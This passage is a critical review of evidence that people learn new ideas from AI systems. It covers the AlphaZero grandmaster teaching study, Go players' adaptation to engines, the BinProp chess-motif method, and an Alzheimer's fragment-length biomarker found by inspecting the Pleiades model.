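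Each player worked on three or four concepts. In the first phase, they tried to solve four puzzles for each concept without being told which puzzles belonged together. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuation and some of its other calculations. In the third, they tried four new puzzles for each concept. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or third phase and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The totals of 36 or 48 puzzles per player count the first set twice, so each player saw 24 or 32 different positions.

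The preprint gives the scores as percentages, which imply these counts:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All four | 25% | 46% | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

The journal article gives the fourth player's final score as 7 of 15, but its stated gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16 better, as does the preprint's 44 percent. The discrepancy does not affect the conclusion, because the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before in either case. The first player, by contrast, accounts for five of the 11 extra puzzles solved.

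Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. According to the journal article, each player received a different set of concepts, but according to the thesis there was some overlap in the puzzles, so the 13 concepts may not all be distinct. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, which matches the counts (11/13 ≈ 0.85). Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant.

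That standard error is too small for these results. The least scattered set of whole numbers that fits them is five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one, three zeros and two losses of one, and even that set has a standard error of about 0.32. The average gain would then be 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of seven, which is still fairly strong evidence if the concepts are independent. A cruder test, based only on whether scores rose or fell, gives weaker evidence. If teaching had no effect, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11 percent of the time.

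### A concept that one player seemed to learn

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for one concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. The researchers describe the positions in detail, so readers can see what the player might have learned.

In the first puzzle, White has to develop a bishop. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero played it to g5 to provoke Black into attacking it with a pawn, then retreated it to e3. This weakens the protection around Black's king because the pawn now stands on h6 instead of h7, although White seems to have lost time.

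One of the lines AlphaZero calculated shows why this matters. Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen takes a pawn there. Black's knight then jumps to g4, uncovering a bishop's attack on the queen. White ignores the threat and takes the knight. The bishop takes the queen, and White recaptures. White has given up a queen, worth 9 points on the beginner's scale, for a bishop, a knight and a pawn, worth 7, and goes on developing pieces. White is better if Black's pawn is on h6 but lost if it is on h7.

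After seeing the analysis, the player gave two other reasons for the bishop move, both conventional. It makes Black's plan of advancing the f-pawn less effective, and the pawn on h6 gives White's g-pawn a target for opening lines. The queen sacrifice is more striking, but it appears in a side line, and the preferred continuation printed in the thesis has no sacrifice. Because the method tests a vector on the preferred continuation, the sacrifice may not be part of the concept.

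In the second puzzle, White's king stands on b1. The grandmaster wanted to push a kingside pawn, but AlphaZero moved its queen to d2. This keeps Black's knight out of e4, protects a pawn and prepares to advance the b-pawn in front of White's king. In one long line, White gives up that pawn, lets Black's queen capture it with check, and then brings both rooks across the board to attack Black's king.

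Neither of the two puzzles solved after the lesson requires a move as unusual as the queen sacrifice. In one, White moves a bishop to b3, forcing a black rook into passive defense before White starts play on the other side of the board. In the other, Black moves a bishop to c6, which discourages White from advancing the f-pawn and improves Black's own pieces. Both moves are examples of prophylaxis, restricting the opponent before taking action, which strong players study from early on. The player may still have learned to apply it in less obvious places.

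Chance could also produce this result. If the grandmaster could already have solved exactly two of the eight puzzles, a random division would place both in the final test about 21 percent of the time (6 of 28 cases), and the score would rise from zero to two without any learning. Since the researchers chose this example from 13 because it went well, the score alone is weak evidence.

### A concept that did not transfer

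The preprint also describes a concept that a grandmaster did not learn. In two of its examples, AlphaZero advances a White pawn, to g4 on one side of the board and to a4 on the other. Such advances gain space and can open lines for an attack. But pawns can't move backwards, so the advances are permanent, and they may leave squares behind them that no pawn can protect. It is hard to judge when the extra space is worth the weakened squares.

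Unfamiliar moves probably weren't the obstacle, since people who studied AlphaZero's games by hand had already identified its tendency to play moves such as a4, as Schut notes. A player would need to learn from the examples how to tell positions where the advance works from similar ones where it doesn't. Four solved puzzles, all positive examples, give very little information about that difference. A network student could learn from many more prototypes and go through them 50 times, so a concept that passes the teachability test may still be very hard to teach to a person in four examples.

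### Did the players learn the concepts or something else?

The study included a control for the network student but not for the grandmasters. A control group of comparable grandmasters would have seen AlphaZero's solutions to random positions and then taken the same final test. Without that group, an improvement could come from practice with the format or from a general expectation that the right answer will be quiet and surprising.

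Schut and colleagues concede in the journal article that the lesson may have primed players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves, but argue that grandmasters do this routinely and are less open to such priming than weaker players. The thesis states that the study had no baseline test on a concept the players had not been taught. It adds that learning to look for the kinds of patterns an engine would consider would be a good outcome anyway. That is true for a chess player, but if random AlphaZero games teach the same lesson, teaching it does not require extracting concepts from the network.

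*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) used chess puzzles to teach learners about forks and pins. Each learner saw recommended moves with no explanation, a placebo explanation, or an explanation they could act on. A similar placebo control for grandmasters could use AlphaZero's analysis of equally difficult positions that do not share a concept. If the group taught with real prototypes still improved more, the concept itself would be the likely reason.

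Another problem is that the marking rule could understate or overstate learning. In the final phase, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one, which the researchers marked as wrong. The researchers suggest that these players had learned the concept but fell back on familiar strategies, in which case the scores would understate learning. But a player might also mention a move and reject it because they still don't see why it works. The scores could overstate learning because a player who has only become better at guessing AlphaZero's moves, without understanding them, receives full marks.

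*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* questions whether missing concepts caused the original mistakes. It argues that players often know an idea and notice it in a position, but miss a critical move several steps later or find it hard to weigh the idea against others. The bishop move to g5 fits this account well. Provoking a pawn move is a familiar device, but AlphaZero stood out by calculating that White could safely lose the queen. If that is the usual pattern, the puzzles measure calculation as much as knowledge.

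To separate these possibilities, researchers could show players the critical line after the final phase and ask them to judge the position at its end. A player who understands the concept but missed a move should now evaluate the position correctly. Researchers could also include decoys, positions that resemble the prototypes but where AlphaZero plays the conventional move. A player who has learned only to prefer surprising moves would do badly on these.

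### Teaching without a description

Schut and colleagues deliberately gave the players no name or verbal explanation for any concept, because chess players commonly learn from themed puzzles and a bad description could distort the idea. As a result, the study can't show that anyone stated a new concept correctly. The researchers describe the concept behind the bishop and queen moves as using tactical weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of pieces, but they warn that their explanations may not capture its depth. Their description would also fit a large share of good grandmaster moves, so it can't be used to predict which new positions belong to the concept.

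They tried to interpret the new vectors by relating them to human concepts. For each new concept, they fitted a regression that predicts its presence in a position from the presence of labelled concepts, and did the same in the other direction. They drew the statistically significant relations as arrows in a graph. The concept from the two puzzles had strong links to space and to recapturing pieces. As a check, they trained students on a concept. In the two cases shown, this training helped more with linked concepts than with unlinked ones.

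The links are plausible, but they fall far short of describing the new concepts. The whole graph contains 180,609 of 625,681 possible arrows, or 29 percent, so most concepts are related to many others. Knowing that a plan involves space and recaptures would not have led anyone to the bishop move. Because the graph explains a new concept only through its links to human ones, it can describe only the part that overlaps with what people already know.

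The researchers suspect that people have fixed expectations about which concepts matter in which positions, while AlphaZero applies and combines the same concepts more freely. AlphaZero also puts less weight on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. It searches for the best move, whereas people may choose one that exploits an opponent's tiredness or lack of time. The researchers' account suggests a modest kind of novelty, in which familiar ideas are weighted or combined differently. The chess in the published examples fits this account better than it fits an idea with no human elements.

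The method can find only concepts that correspond to a sparse linear direction, and it assigns one concept to each plan, although a plan may depend on several. The players also had limited time and could not test their own moves against AlphaZero. The researchers suggest letting them do so, because seeing how AlphaZero refutes a move would teach players why it rejected that move.

### Extensions and the missing replication

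*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) develops the comparison between good and bad lines in another direction. It trains a sparse autoencoder on pairs of activations, each of which joins the starting position to a later position from either the best line or a worse one. The features fall into two groups, $\mathbf{c}$ for what the lines share and $\mathbf{d}$ for what distinguishes them, and training adds the penalty

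$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\|\mathbf{c}^{+}-\mathbf{c}^{-}\|_1+\|\mathbf{d}^{+}\odot\mathbf{d}^{-}\|_1\right]$$

The first term discourages shared features from differing between the two lines. The second multiplies each distinguishing feature's value in one line by its value in the other, so it penalises features that are active in both. Schut and colleagues fit a separate vector to each position and check afterwards whether it applies elsewhere. A dictionary trained on many positions has to reuse the same features across them, which should make it harder to mistake an accident of one position for a concept. The approach addresses how to extract planning concepts, but not whether people can learn them.

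No one appears to have published a replication of the grandmaster study. AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, and the researchers withheld individual answers for privacy, so outsiders can't repeat the extraction exactly or recalculate the standard error. But the puzzles given to the players are public. Another team could teach them to a larger sample of strong players, give a control group unrelated AlphaZero puzzles, and test everyone on the same new positions. Researchers could also run the extraction method on the open-source Leela Chess Zero to see whether a second network yields the same concepts.

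## What players learned from engines without looking inside them

The four grandmasters in the AlphaZero study worked on positions that researchers had chosen by examining AlphaZero's activations. Most professionals learn from engines more simply, by studying the moves and evaluations on a screen. Interpretability helps people learn only if they can learn something from it that they would not learn this way. The best records of this ordinary practice come from Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory.

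### Move 37

Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it towards the edge. David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, says in an interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Its developers put the chance of a human choosing the move at one in 10,000, according to *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026).

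Silver adds that players now consider the move reasonable and that it has become part of Go knowledge. The shoulder hit was an old idea, but the judgement that it could be worth playing so far from the edge was new. Professionals now play moves like it. They can copy that judgement without knowing what it depends on, so Hewitt and colleagues may still be right that nobody has understood the concept behind the move.

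### Better moves after 2016

To measure whether professionals improved, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million of their moves from 1950 to 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, they had the superhuman program KataGo choose its own move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after each. The quality of the player's move is

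$$Q=100-(w_{\text{engine}}-w_{\text{player}})$$

where both $w$ are win rates in percent. If KataGo's move leads to a win rate of 52 percent and the player's to 49, the player's move scores 97.

Quality changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply. The team also measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence no earlier game in the database had followed. These moves began to come earlier in the game after 2016, although a growing database should push them later. They also became better. The team's regression gives these average qualities, in percentage points relative to ordinary moves before superhuman engines:

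| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First move that made the game new | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Moves that left known paths used to be about 0.6 points worse than other moves, and are now about 0.1 points worse. They improved by 1.11 points, while other moves improved by 0.60. But each game has only one such move out of about 60, so these moves directly account for only about 3 percent of the average improvement. Novelty may have helped indirectly, by leading players into positions where they then chose well, but the team acknowledges that it has not established that novelty caused the improvement.

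Players could also have improved by memorising engine moves, a possibility that Shin and colleagues tested. About 40 percent of the players' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60 percent improved too. Players also replied better when their opponent had just departed from KataGo's choice. Moves 21 to 50 improved as well, even though 99 percent of games are already new by move 21, so nobody could have memorised an answer for the whole board.

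These tests rule out the simplest kind of memorisation, but others remain possible. A player may have memorised an engine's second choice, or a different engine's first choice, and neither would count as a match. Go players also memorise sequences for a single corner, which can recur on boards that are new as a whole, so a memorised sequence played at move 25 would look like independent judgement in this analysis.

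### Watching an engine and questioning one

Professionals gained little from simply seeing AlphaGo's moves. An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), compared 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals with the choices of Leela Zero, an open-source engine. The gap in win rate between the professionals' moves and the engine's hardly narrowed in the 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It narrowed markedly after Leela Zero became available in October 2017, but only in the first 50 moves of each game.

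DeepMind had published a limited number of AlphaGo's games. With Leela Zero and the study tools built on it, players could enter any position and see several candidate moves, the win rate after each, and the engine's predicted continuation. They could also try their own move and see how the engine would exploit any weakness in it.

South Korean players who were doing military service when the engines arrived provided a comparison group. They had little time to study and no powerful computer, and their moves did not improve. After the release of Leela Zero, the gap narrowed by 0.28 percentage points more for players with access than for those in the army (standard error 0.09). When only AlphaGo's games were available, the difference was 0.08 points (standard error 0.13). Serving in the army before engines existed had no clear effect on move quality, so military life itself is less likely to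 explain the result.

The team concludes that people learn from an AI's reasoning and not just from its actions. By "reasoning" they mean win rates and expected continuations, which are outputs of the network and its search, so nobody had to examine an activation to obtain them. The comparison can't separate the effect of this extra information from the effect of unlimited practice, which players gained at the same time. A tool that gave only a single move in each position, without a win rate, might have helped nearly as much.

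### Fewer corner patterns, familiar openings

Go players memorise corner sequences called joseki, which are supposed to leave both sides about equal. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, tracked joseki through nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021, counting the first eight alternating moves in the first contested corner as one pattern. For about 15 years, the four most common patterns together made up 8 to 13 percent of the total. After the first strong public engine appeared in February 2017, their share rose to 37 percent. One pattern that players had almost never used before reached 18.7 percent.

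The strongest players converged most on the same opening patterns. By 2021, ten patterns accounted for 66.8 percent of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 percent of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that engines do not explain why a pattern is good, so only the best players understand the new patterns well enough to use them. The difference could also arise because top players spend more time preparing with engines, or have more to lose by playing a pattern that an opponent has analysed. During games, players spent less time on these patterns and more on later moves, as one would expect if they had prepared the patterns at home.

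The results on diversity and novelty are compatible because they concern different parts of the game. Players can all adopt the same few corner patterns and still combine them into whole-board positions that nobody has seen.

At a coarser level, the openings changed much less. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) classified 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 by their first two moves. Only 256 such openings appear in the records, and eight of them cover 90 percent of games. The year-to-year change in how often each opening was played spiked in 2018, then returned to its level before AlphaGo. No new family of openings appeared, and the disruption was modest compared with that of the 1930s, when young Japanese professionals abandoned openings that had lasted for centuries.

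Players may have kept their new openings even though the measure returned to its earlier level, because it tracks only year-to-year change. If an opening's share rises from 20 to 60 percent in one year and stays there, the measure is high for that year and zero for the next. Beheim's stronger evidence is that the main families of openings remained the same. Later engines trained without human games settled on many of the same openings, which he takes as a sign that centuries of human play had already found good ones. Silver similarly reports that AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from self-play, first rediscovered the joseki that humans use and then replaced some of them with its own, which professionals now study.

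Engines mainly changed what players do after the first few moves. Players now know different sequences and rank them differently, which does not require a new idea about the game.

### More tangled positions, beginning before AlphaGo

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) looked for a change in style that would not show up in counts of openings. They measured what they call strategic tension, which is high when the fates of many parts of the board depend on one another.

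To calculate tension, the researchers treat each connected group of stones and each disputed area as a point in a network. They place a stone at random and use KataGo to estimate how this changes who is likely to own each part of the board. The link between two parts is strong if they tend to change together, and its strength also depends on distance, area and how easily a group could be captured. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, which grows when many parts are strongly linked at once. For example, tension is 1 for two parts joined by a link of strength 1, and 2 for three parts all joined to each other by such links.

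The team added up the average tension over the first 200 moves of professional games from 1980 to 2026. This total rose, with $R^2=0.643$ and $p=0.002$ for a straight line fitted to four-year averages of about 150 games each. However, there are only a dozen of these averages, and a straight line describes them poorly. Tension was fairly flat until 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before the rise.

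AlphaGo can't have caused a rise that began eight years before its match with Lee Sedol. Cerioli and colleagues point to earlier programs that used tree search, such as Crazy Stone. But those programs could not yet beat top professionals, and the timing is the only evidence for their influence. The later peak fits AlphaGo better, although some of it may continue the earlier trend.

Beginners' games have more tension than professionals' games because beginners crowd their stones together and fight over every group, so higher tension isn't in itself a sign of skill. The team therefore argues that general improvement can't explain the rise among professionals, since improvement should have lowered tension. They conclude that professionals have learned to leave more of the board unsettled, as engines do. But professionals since 2016 also play slightly closer to the previous move, touch enemy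 stones more often and capture more of them, and these habits accompany high tension in beginners' games too. The team thinks these habits are an unlikely explanation, but a fashion for close fighting would be hard to distinguish from a new ability to manage the whole board.

### What game records can't separate

A professional who plays better after studying with an engine may have understood something, memorised more, trained more efficiently or followed a fashion. Game records contain the moves but not the reasons for them, so these causes can be hard to tell apart. Someone who understands why a new joseki works and someone who has only memorised it will play the same moves. More efficient training could improve a player's moves throughout the opening without adding any idea that was not already in textbooks. Following a fashion can also improve measured quality if the fashionable moves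 happen to be the ones KataGo rates highest.

The measure of quality has a related weakness, because KataGo is used to rate players' moves and is also the kind of program they study with. This is less of a problem because KataGo is much stronger than any human. In the Korean games, the winners' moves were also closer to the engine's standard, with an average gap of 3.43 percentage points, compared with 3.88 for the losers. Playing more like an engine is therefore associated with winning, but this is not evidence that players know why the engine's moves are good.

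People in the Go world doubt that players understand the moves they learn from AI. Nam Chi-hyung, a Go professor at Myongji University, says top players have not yet worked out the general principles behind AI moves, in an article quoted by Graham in the TalkChess forum thread *Article*. A player quoted there describes learning from AI as developing a gut feeling, not reasoning through each move. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes professionals replicating AI moves in daily training and reports that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches AI's choices more than 37 percent of the time. That figure is less striking given that professionals since 1950 matched KataGo on about 40 percent of their opening moves, though the two figures may cover different parts of the game.

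Decoys like those suggested for the grandmaster study would help here too. Each decoy would look like a position where a new move works, but a small difference would make the move fail. A player who understood the move should be able to say what the difference was.

### The march of the rook's pawn

Chess players extracted an idea from an engine's games and put it into words. Sadler and Regan devote a chapter of *Game Changer* (2019) to what they call the march of the rook's pawn. When the opponent has castled on the king's side, AlphaZero often advances the pawn on that edge of the board to the sixth rank. There the pawn takes squares away from the enemy king and can restrict its movement for the rest of the game.

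Players had long pushed this pawn to open lines for an attack. AlphaZero's games suggested that the advance is often worth making even without an immediate attack, because it restricts the opponent for a long time. This is a new weighting of a familiar idea, and anyone can state it, try it and check it with an engine. It is more legible than any of the concepts in the grandmaster study, which had no names.

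Professionals appear to have adopted the pawn advance. ChessBase's *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)* calls it perhaps the most popularised idea of the neural-network engines. In *A model Grunfeld for White*, Sadler says it is a well-known theme in modern human chess that AlphaZero influenced, and that Magnus Carlsen has used it often in one family of openings. These are experienced observers' judgements rather than measurements. Measuring the uptake would mean counting how often grandmasters advanced the pawn in comparable positions before and after AlphaZero's games appeared. Even a clear rise might be due as much to the later engines that players use every day as to AlphaZero. Beheim cites studies of chess that found only gradual changes in openings and no clear jump in human skill after AlphaZero, so any effect on overall results was probably small.

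Sadler, a grandmaster, also gives a good example of how a strong player can learn from an engine without looking inside it. In *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal*, he recalls an AlphaZero game in which it moved the other rook's pawn one square forward, to a4. He couldn't see the point, and none of his own engines rated the move highly. After some time and a good deal of effort, he worked out how AlphaZero would meet the most natural reply, which had not been played in the game. When he later had the chance to check this line with AlphaZero, its response confirmed his guess. He had tested a hypothesis about the program's plan using only its moves.

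### Explanations as small programs

Press and Golubev try to automate some of that effort. Their method, BinProp, has a language model propose chess ideas, called motifs, as short Python programs. Each program takes a position and returns True or False. A simple one checks whether the player to move is ahead in material.

The method first builds a collection of generally useful motifs. It tests each proposal on 100,000 positions that the engine Stockfish considers good for the player to move, $W$, and 100,000 that it considers bad, $L$:

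$$\Delta(f)=P(f=\text{True}\mid W)-P(f=\text{True}\mid L)$$

A material advantage appears in 61.5 percent of the good positions and 5.5 percent of the bad ones, so the difference, $\Delta$, is 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a motif if $\Delta$ exceeds one percentage point and the motif does not overlap too much with a better one. The language model receives the results and tries again, for 100 rounds.

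To explain why one move is better than another, BinProp compares positions that Stockfish reaches after each. It selects motifs that are usually true after the better move and false after the worse one, and prioritizes those with a large $\Delta$.

A motif can easily pass this comparison for the wrong reason. In one of the paper's examples, the better move is a pawn capture on d4 and the worse one is a queen capture on b5. "Black has a pawn on d6" is true in the sample positions after the better move and false in those after the worse one, so it separates the two groups without explaining the advantage. To expose such motifs, the researchers use what they call nearby negatives. They follow a good line for several moves, then have the player with the advantage make a weaker move that loses it. The resulting board still resembles the good positions, and the pawn is still on d6, so the motif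 returns True although the advantage has gone.

Each motif is tested on 24 new positions, of which eight are good ones, eight come from the worse move and eight are nearby negatives. Its score is its lowest accuracy on any of the three groups. If the pawn motif were right on every position in the first two groups but wrong on every nearby negative, it would score zero.

The researchers ran this test on 100 positions from master games. They compared BinProp with simply asking the same language models for motifs:

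| Language model | Asked directly | With BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% |

All eight tested models improved, and the method also raised scores in Go. The models' answers to direct questions tended to include incidental details, such as the squares the two queens stood on.

The scores are still low. A program that answered True or False at random would average about 35 percent, because the score is the lowest of three accuracies, each around 50 percent, and the lowest usually falls below 50. Real motifs can do worse because they tend to give the same answer on similar boards, and a motif that is wrong about a whole group scores zero. BinProp removes many bad explanations, but the average motif it selects is not yet a reliable guide to which nearby positions are good.

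The researchers also used the correct answers to pick, for each position, the best motif that any of the eight models had selected. This raised the average score to 66 percent, which they take as a sign that better selection could help. But picking the best of 24 random programs in the same way would give about 60 percent, so most of the rise could come from chance.

### What titled players preferred

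Fifteen titled players, most of them FIDE Masters, compared explanations from BinProp with explanations from direct questioning, without knowing which was which. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9 percent of 232 responses, with a 95 percent interval from 48.5 to 70.9. On questions where they all agreed, the figure was 74.6 percent, with an interval from 48.4 to 94.7. Both intervals include 50 percent, so the players may have had no real preference. Two players who judged the same question agreed only 63 percent of the time.

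The players said which explanation they found better but did not then have to choose moves in new positions, so the study can't show that BinProp's explanations teach anything. The evidence that high-scoring motifs contain useful information about chess is somewhat better. The researchers built simple evaluators from sets of ten motifs, and the evaluators built from higher-scoring sets more often matched Stockfish's choice of the better continuation, with a correlation of 0.66.

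BinProp uses Stockfish to supply positions and evaluations but never examines its network, and Press and Golubev state that they do not test whether a motif reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. A motif such as "the opponent's pieces are tied to passive defence" may separate good positions from bad ones even if Stockfish does not compute it. Most of the motifs are familiar, such as extra material, passed pawns or a pair of bishops. One of the more unusual ones compares the share of each side's legal moves that would risk losing the moved piece. This quantifies the familiar idea that having few safe moves is bad.

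The researchers also tested Concept-Guided Chess Commentary, a method published by another team in 2025 that does look inside an engine. It uses 21 concept probes in Leela Chess Zero and gives the five most relevant concepts to a language model, which writes a comment. With Fable 5 as the language model, it scored 5.1 percent, little more than direct questioning. This is weak evidence against looking inside, because the comments had to be translated into programs before scoring, the probes cover only human concepts, and BinProp, unlike the commentary method, had built its motifs by testing them on 200,000 positions. But the result shows that probes for familiar concepts do not automatically produce better explanations.

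### What looking inside would have to add

The grandmaster study had no control group. Such a group could spend the same time on positions chosen without looking inside the engine, such as those that share a BinProp motif or those where players most often disagree with the engine. The study taught its grandmasters through moves and continuations, as an ordinary engine does, so its internal method contributed only the choice of puzzles. To be worth using, that method would have to choose better puzzles than a simpler one could.

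Looking inside an engine has a clearer advantage when several outside explanations fit the same moves. Suppose a pawn advance could be explained by the restricted king or by the extra space, and both motifs separate good positions from bad. A researcher could settle which the engine uses by changing the network's representation of each and seeing which change makes it abandon the advance. A player who only wants to win may not need to know, since a reliable motif is useful even if the engine chooses the move for another reason. The answer becomes useful to the player if it predicts exceptions, such as positions where the king is just as restricted but the engine does not advance the pawn.

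Go offers a demanding test of this kind. Professionals have had years of access to engines' win rates and continuations, but according to Nam, they still don't know the principles behind the engines' moves. Researchers could use an interpretability method to look for one, such as a rule for when a shoulder hit on the fifth line is good. The rule would have to predict the engine's choice in positions not used to find it, and players who learned it would have to judge these moves better than players who spent the same time studying with KataGo.

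## Reported discoveries that came from looking inside a model

Outside board games, several teams report that by inspecting a trained network they learned something new about Alzheimer's disease, gene regulation, differences between men's and women's eyes, judges' decisions or the mathematics of knots. To compare these reports, readers need to know what each network learned from, what inspection revealed, how people checked it, and whether the finding would still hold without the network.

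### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

DNA from dying cells circulates in the blood in short fragments. Some of its letters carry chemical tags called methyl groups, in patterns that differ between types of cell, so these patterns can help identify the tissue a fragment came from. Prima Mente, a company that works on brain diseases, trained a model called Pleiades on 1.9 trillion of these letters and tags. The data are proprietary, according to *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, so outsiders can't repeat the training. The company then trained a classifier to recognise Alzheimer's from the blood of 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had the disease. The classifier combines Pleiades' activations for the fragments from each region of the genome, then combines the regions into one prediction per person.

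*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) describes how the interpretability company Goodfire looked for the signals behind these predictions. Probes could read a fragment's methylation and length accurately from Pleiades' last layer, but they were less accurate for its position in the genome. The team then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and estimated how much the prediction would change if each feature became slightly stronger. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely followed fragment length, although the researchers had expected methylation to matter most.

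The disease classifier relied surprisingly heavily on fragment length. Pleiades would be expected to encode length, since it is just the number of letters in a fragment. The evidence for the classifier's reliance is an estimate from small changes, which is weaker than removing the features and measuring the loss. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* mentions that the team also removed the main signals to look for subtler ones, but gives no figures.

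The team looked for DNA lengths that Pleiades might treat specially. In a cell, DNA winds around protein spools to form nucleosomes, with 147 pairs of letters around each core and about 167 including the connecting stretch. Plotted in three dimensions, the activations for different lengths form a U-shaped curve, and the team measured how sharply it bends. The description of the results puts the lowest curvature near 167, but the discussion refers to peaks at 147 and 167. Until someone resolves this contradiction, the curve's shape adds little evidence.

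The researchers then built a classifier that doesn't need Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. They kept the 11 of these 2,478 candidates that their selection procedure chose in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the Oxford group. They combined the 11 in a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, and tested it on 25 people from a separate group called OPTIMA.

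They scored the classifier by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same kind of ranking score that Tomlin and colleagues used for Go terms. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For comparison, they ran the same selection procedure on older kinds of measures.

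| Measures used | AUROC on 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated share of DNA from each cell type | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

### How far 25 people can take the claim

If 12 of the 25 were patients, there would be 156 ways to pair a patient with a healthy person, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean the classifier ranked about 122 pairs correctly. If one patient fell from the top of the ranking to the bottom, 13 pairs would reverse and the AUROC would drop by 0.08. Three such drops would lower the AUROC to 0.53.

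The advantage over methylation is even less certain. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the gap of 0.23 would be only about 1.4 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six. The overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference. Since both classifiers were tested on the same people, a person-by-person comparison would be a better test.

The selection procedure gives limited protection against chance findings. All 100 resamplings drew on the same 81 people, so an accidental difference between patients and controls in that group would appear in most of the resamplings. The only real test is therefore the data from the 25 people in OPTIMA.

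Blood handling could also produce a false signal. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that the type of tube, processing delays, freezing and laboratory preparation can all distort fragment lengths. Goodfire's team tried to reduce such effects by replacing each person's measure for a region with its rank among that person's regions. If a delay lengthened the fragments from every region equally, the ranks would stay the same. But in one common type of tube, a delay lets white blood cells add their own DNA, which could affect some regions more than others and change the ranks. If clinics handled patients' blood differently from controls' blood in both groups, the classifier could pass its test without detecting the disease.

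The team also tested the final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it did no better than guessing (0.51). They suggest that the signal may therefore be specific to Alzheimer's. But a classifier that relied on an artefact of how the Alzheimer's samples were collected would probably fail on the Parkinson's data too, so this result can't tell the two explanations apart.

Fragment length was also better known in this field than "novel class" suggests. Cancer researchers have used it for years. Heuer (2024) found shorter fragments in two groups of patients with ALS, another disease that destroys nerve cells. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research*, a 2025 review, describes notable differences in fragmentation between Alzheimer's patients and healthy people. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease* reports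 detecting Alzheimer's from fragment patterns in a group of 645 people.

However, *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease* compared 35 patients with 35 controls and found almost the same median fragment length, 167 base pairs against 165. These results are compatible, because lengths could differ in particular regions without shifting the overall median. Pleiades may have added a reason to measure length in specific regions and to prioritize it over methylation. The two signals are not fully separate, though, since fragments with less methylation tend to be shorter.

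Goodfire's *Life Sciences*, a page offering the company's services to model developers, calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Prima Mente is a Goodfire customer, and both companies gain if people believe the claim. In its research account, Goodfire is more careful, calling the work an early proof of concept and conceding that fragment length might reflect how the data were collected rather than the disease.

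In January, Goodfire announced that validation in larger groups was under way, but neither company appears to have published the results by early December 2026. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Pleiades is part of a clinical study at 15 British sites, but that study concerns the full model, not the 11 measures. For comparison, Patient Care (2026) reports that an Alzheimer's blood test cleared by the US regulator had a validation study of 1,142 people. It is still unknown whether the hypothesis is true, but anyone with suitable blood data can test it, because the 11 measures can be calculated without Pleiades.

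### Motifs and the turn of the DNA helix

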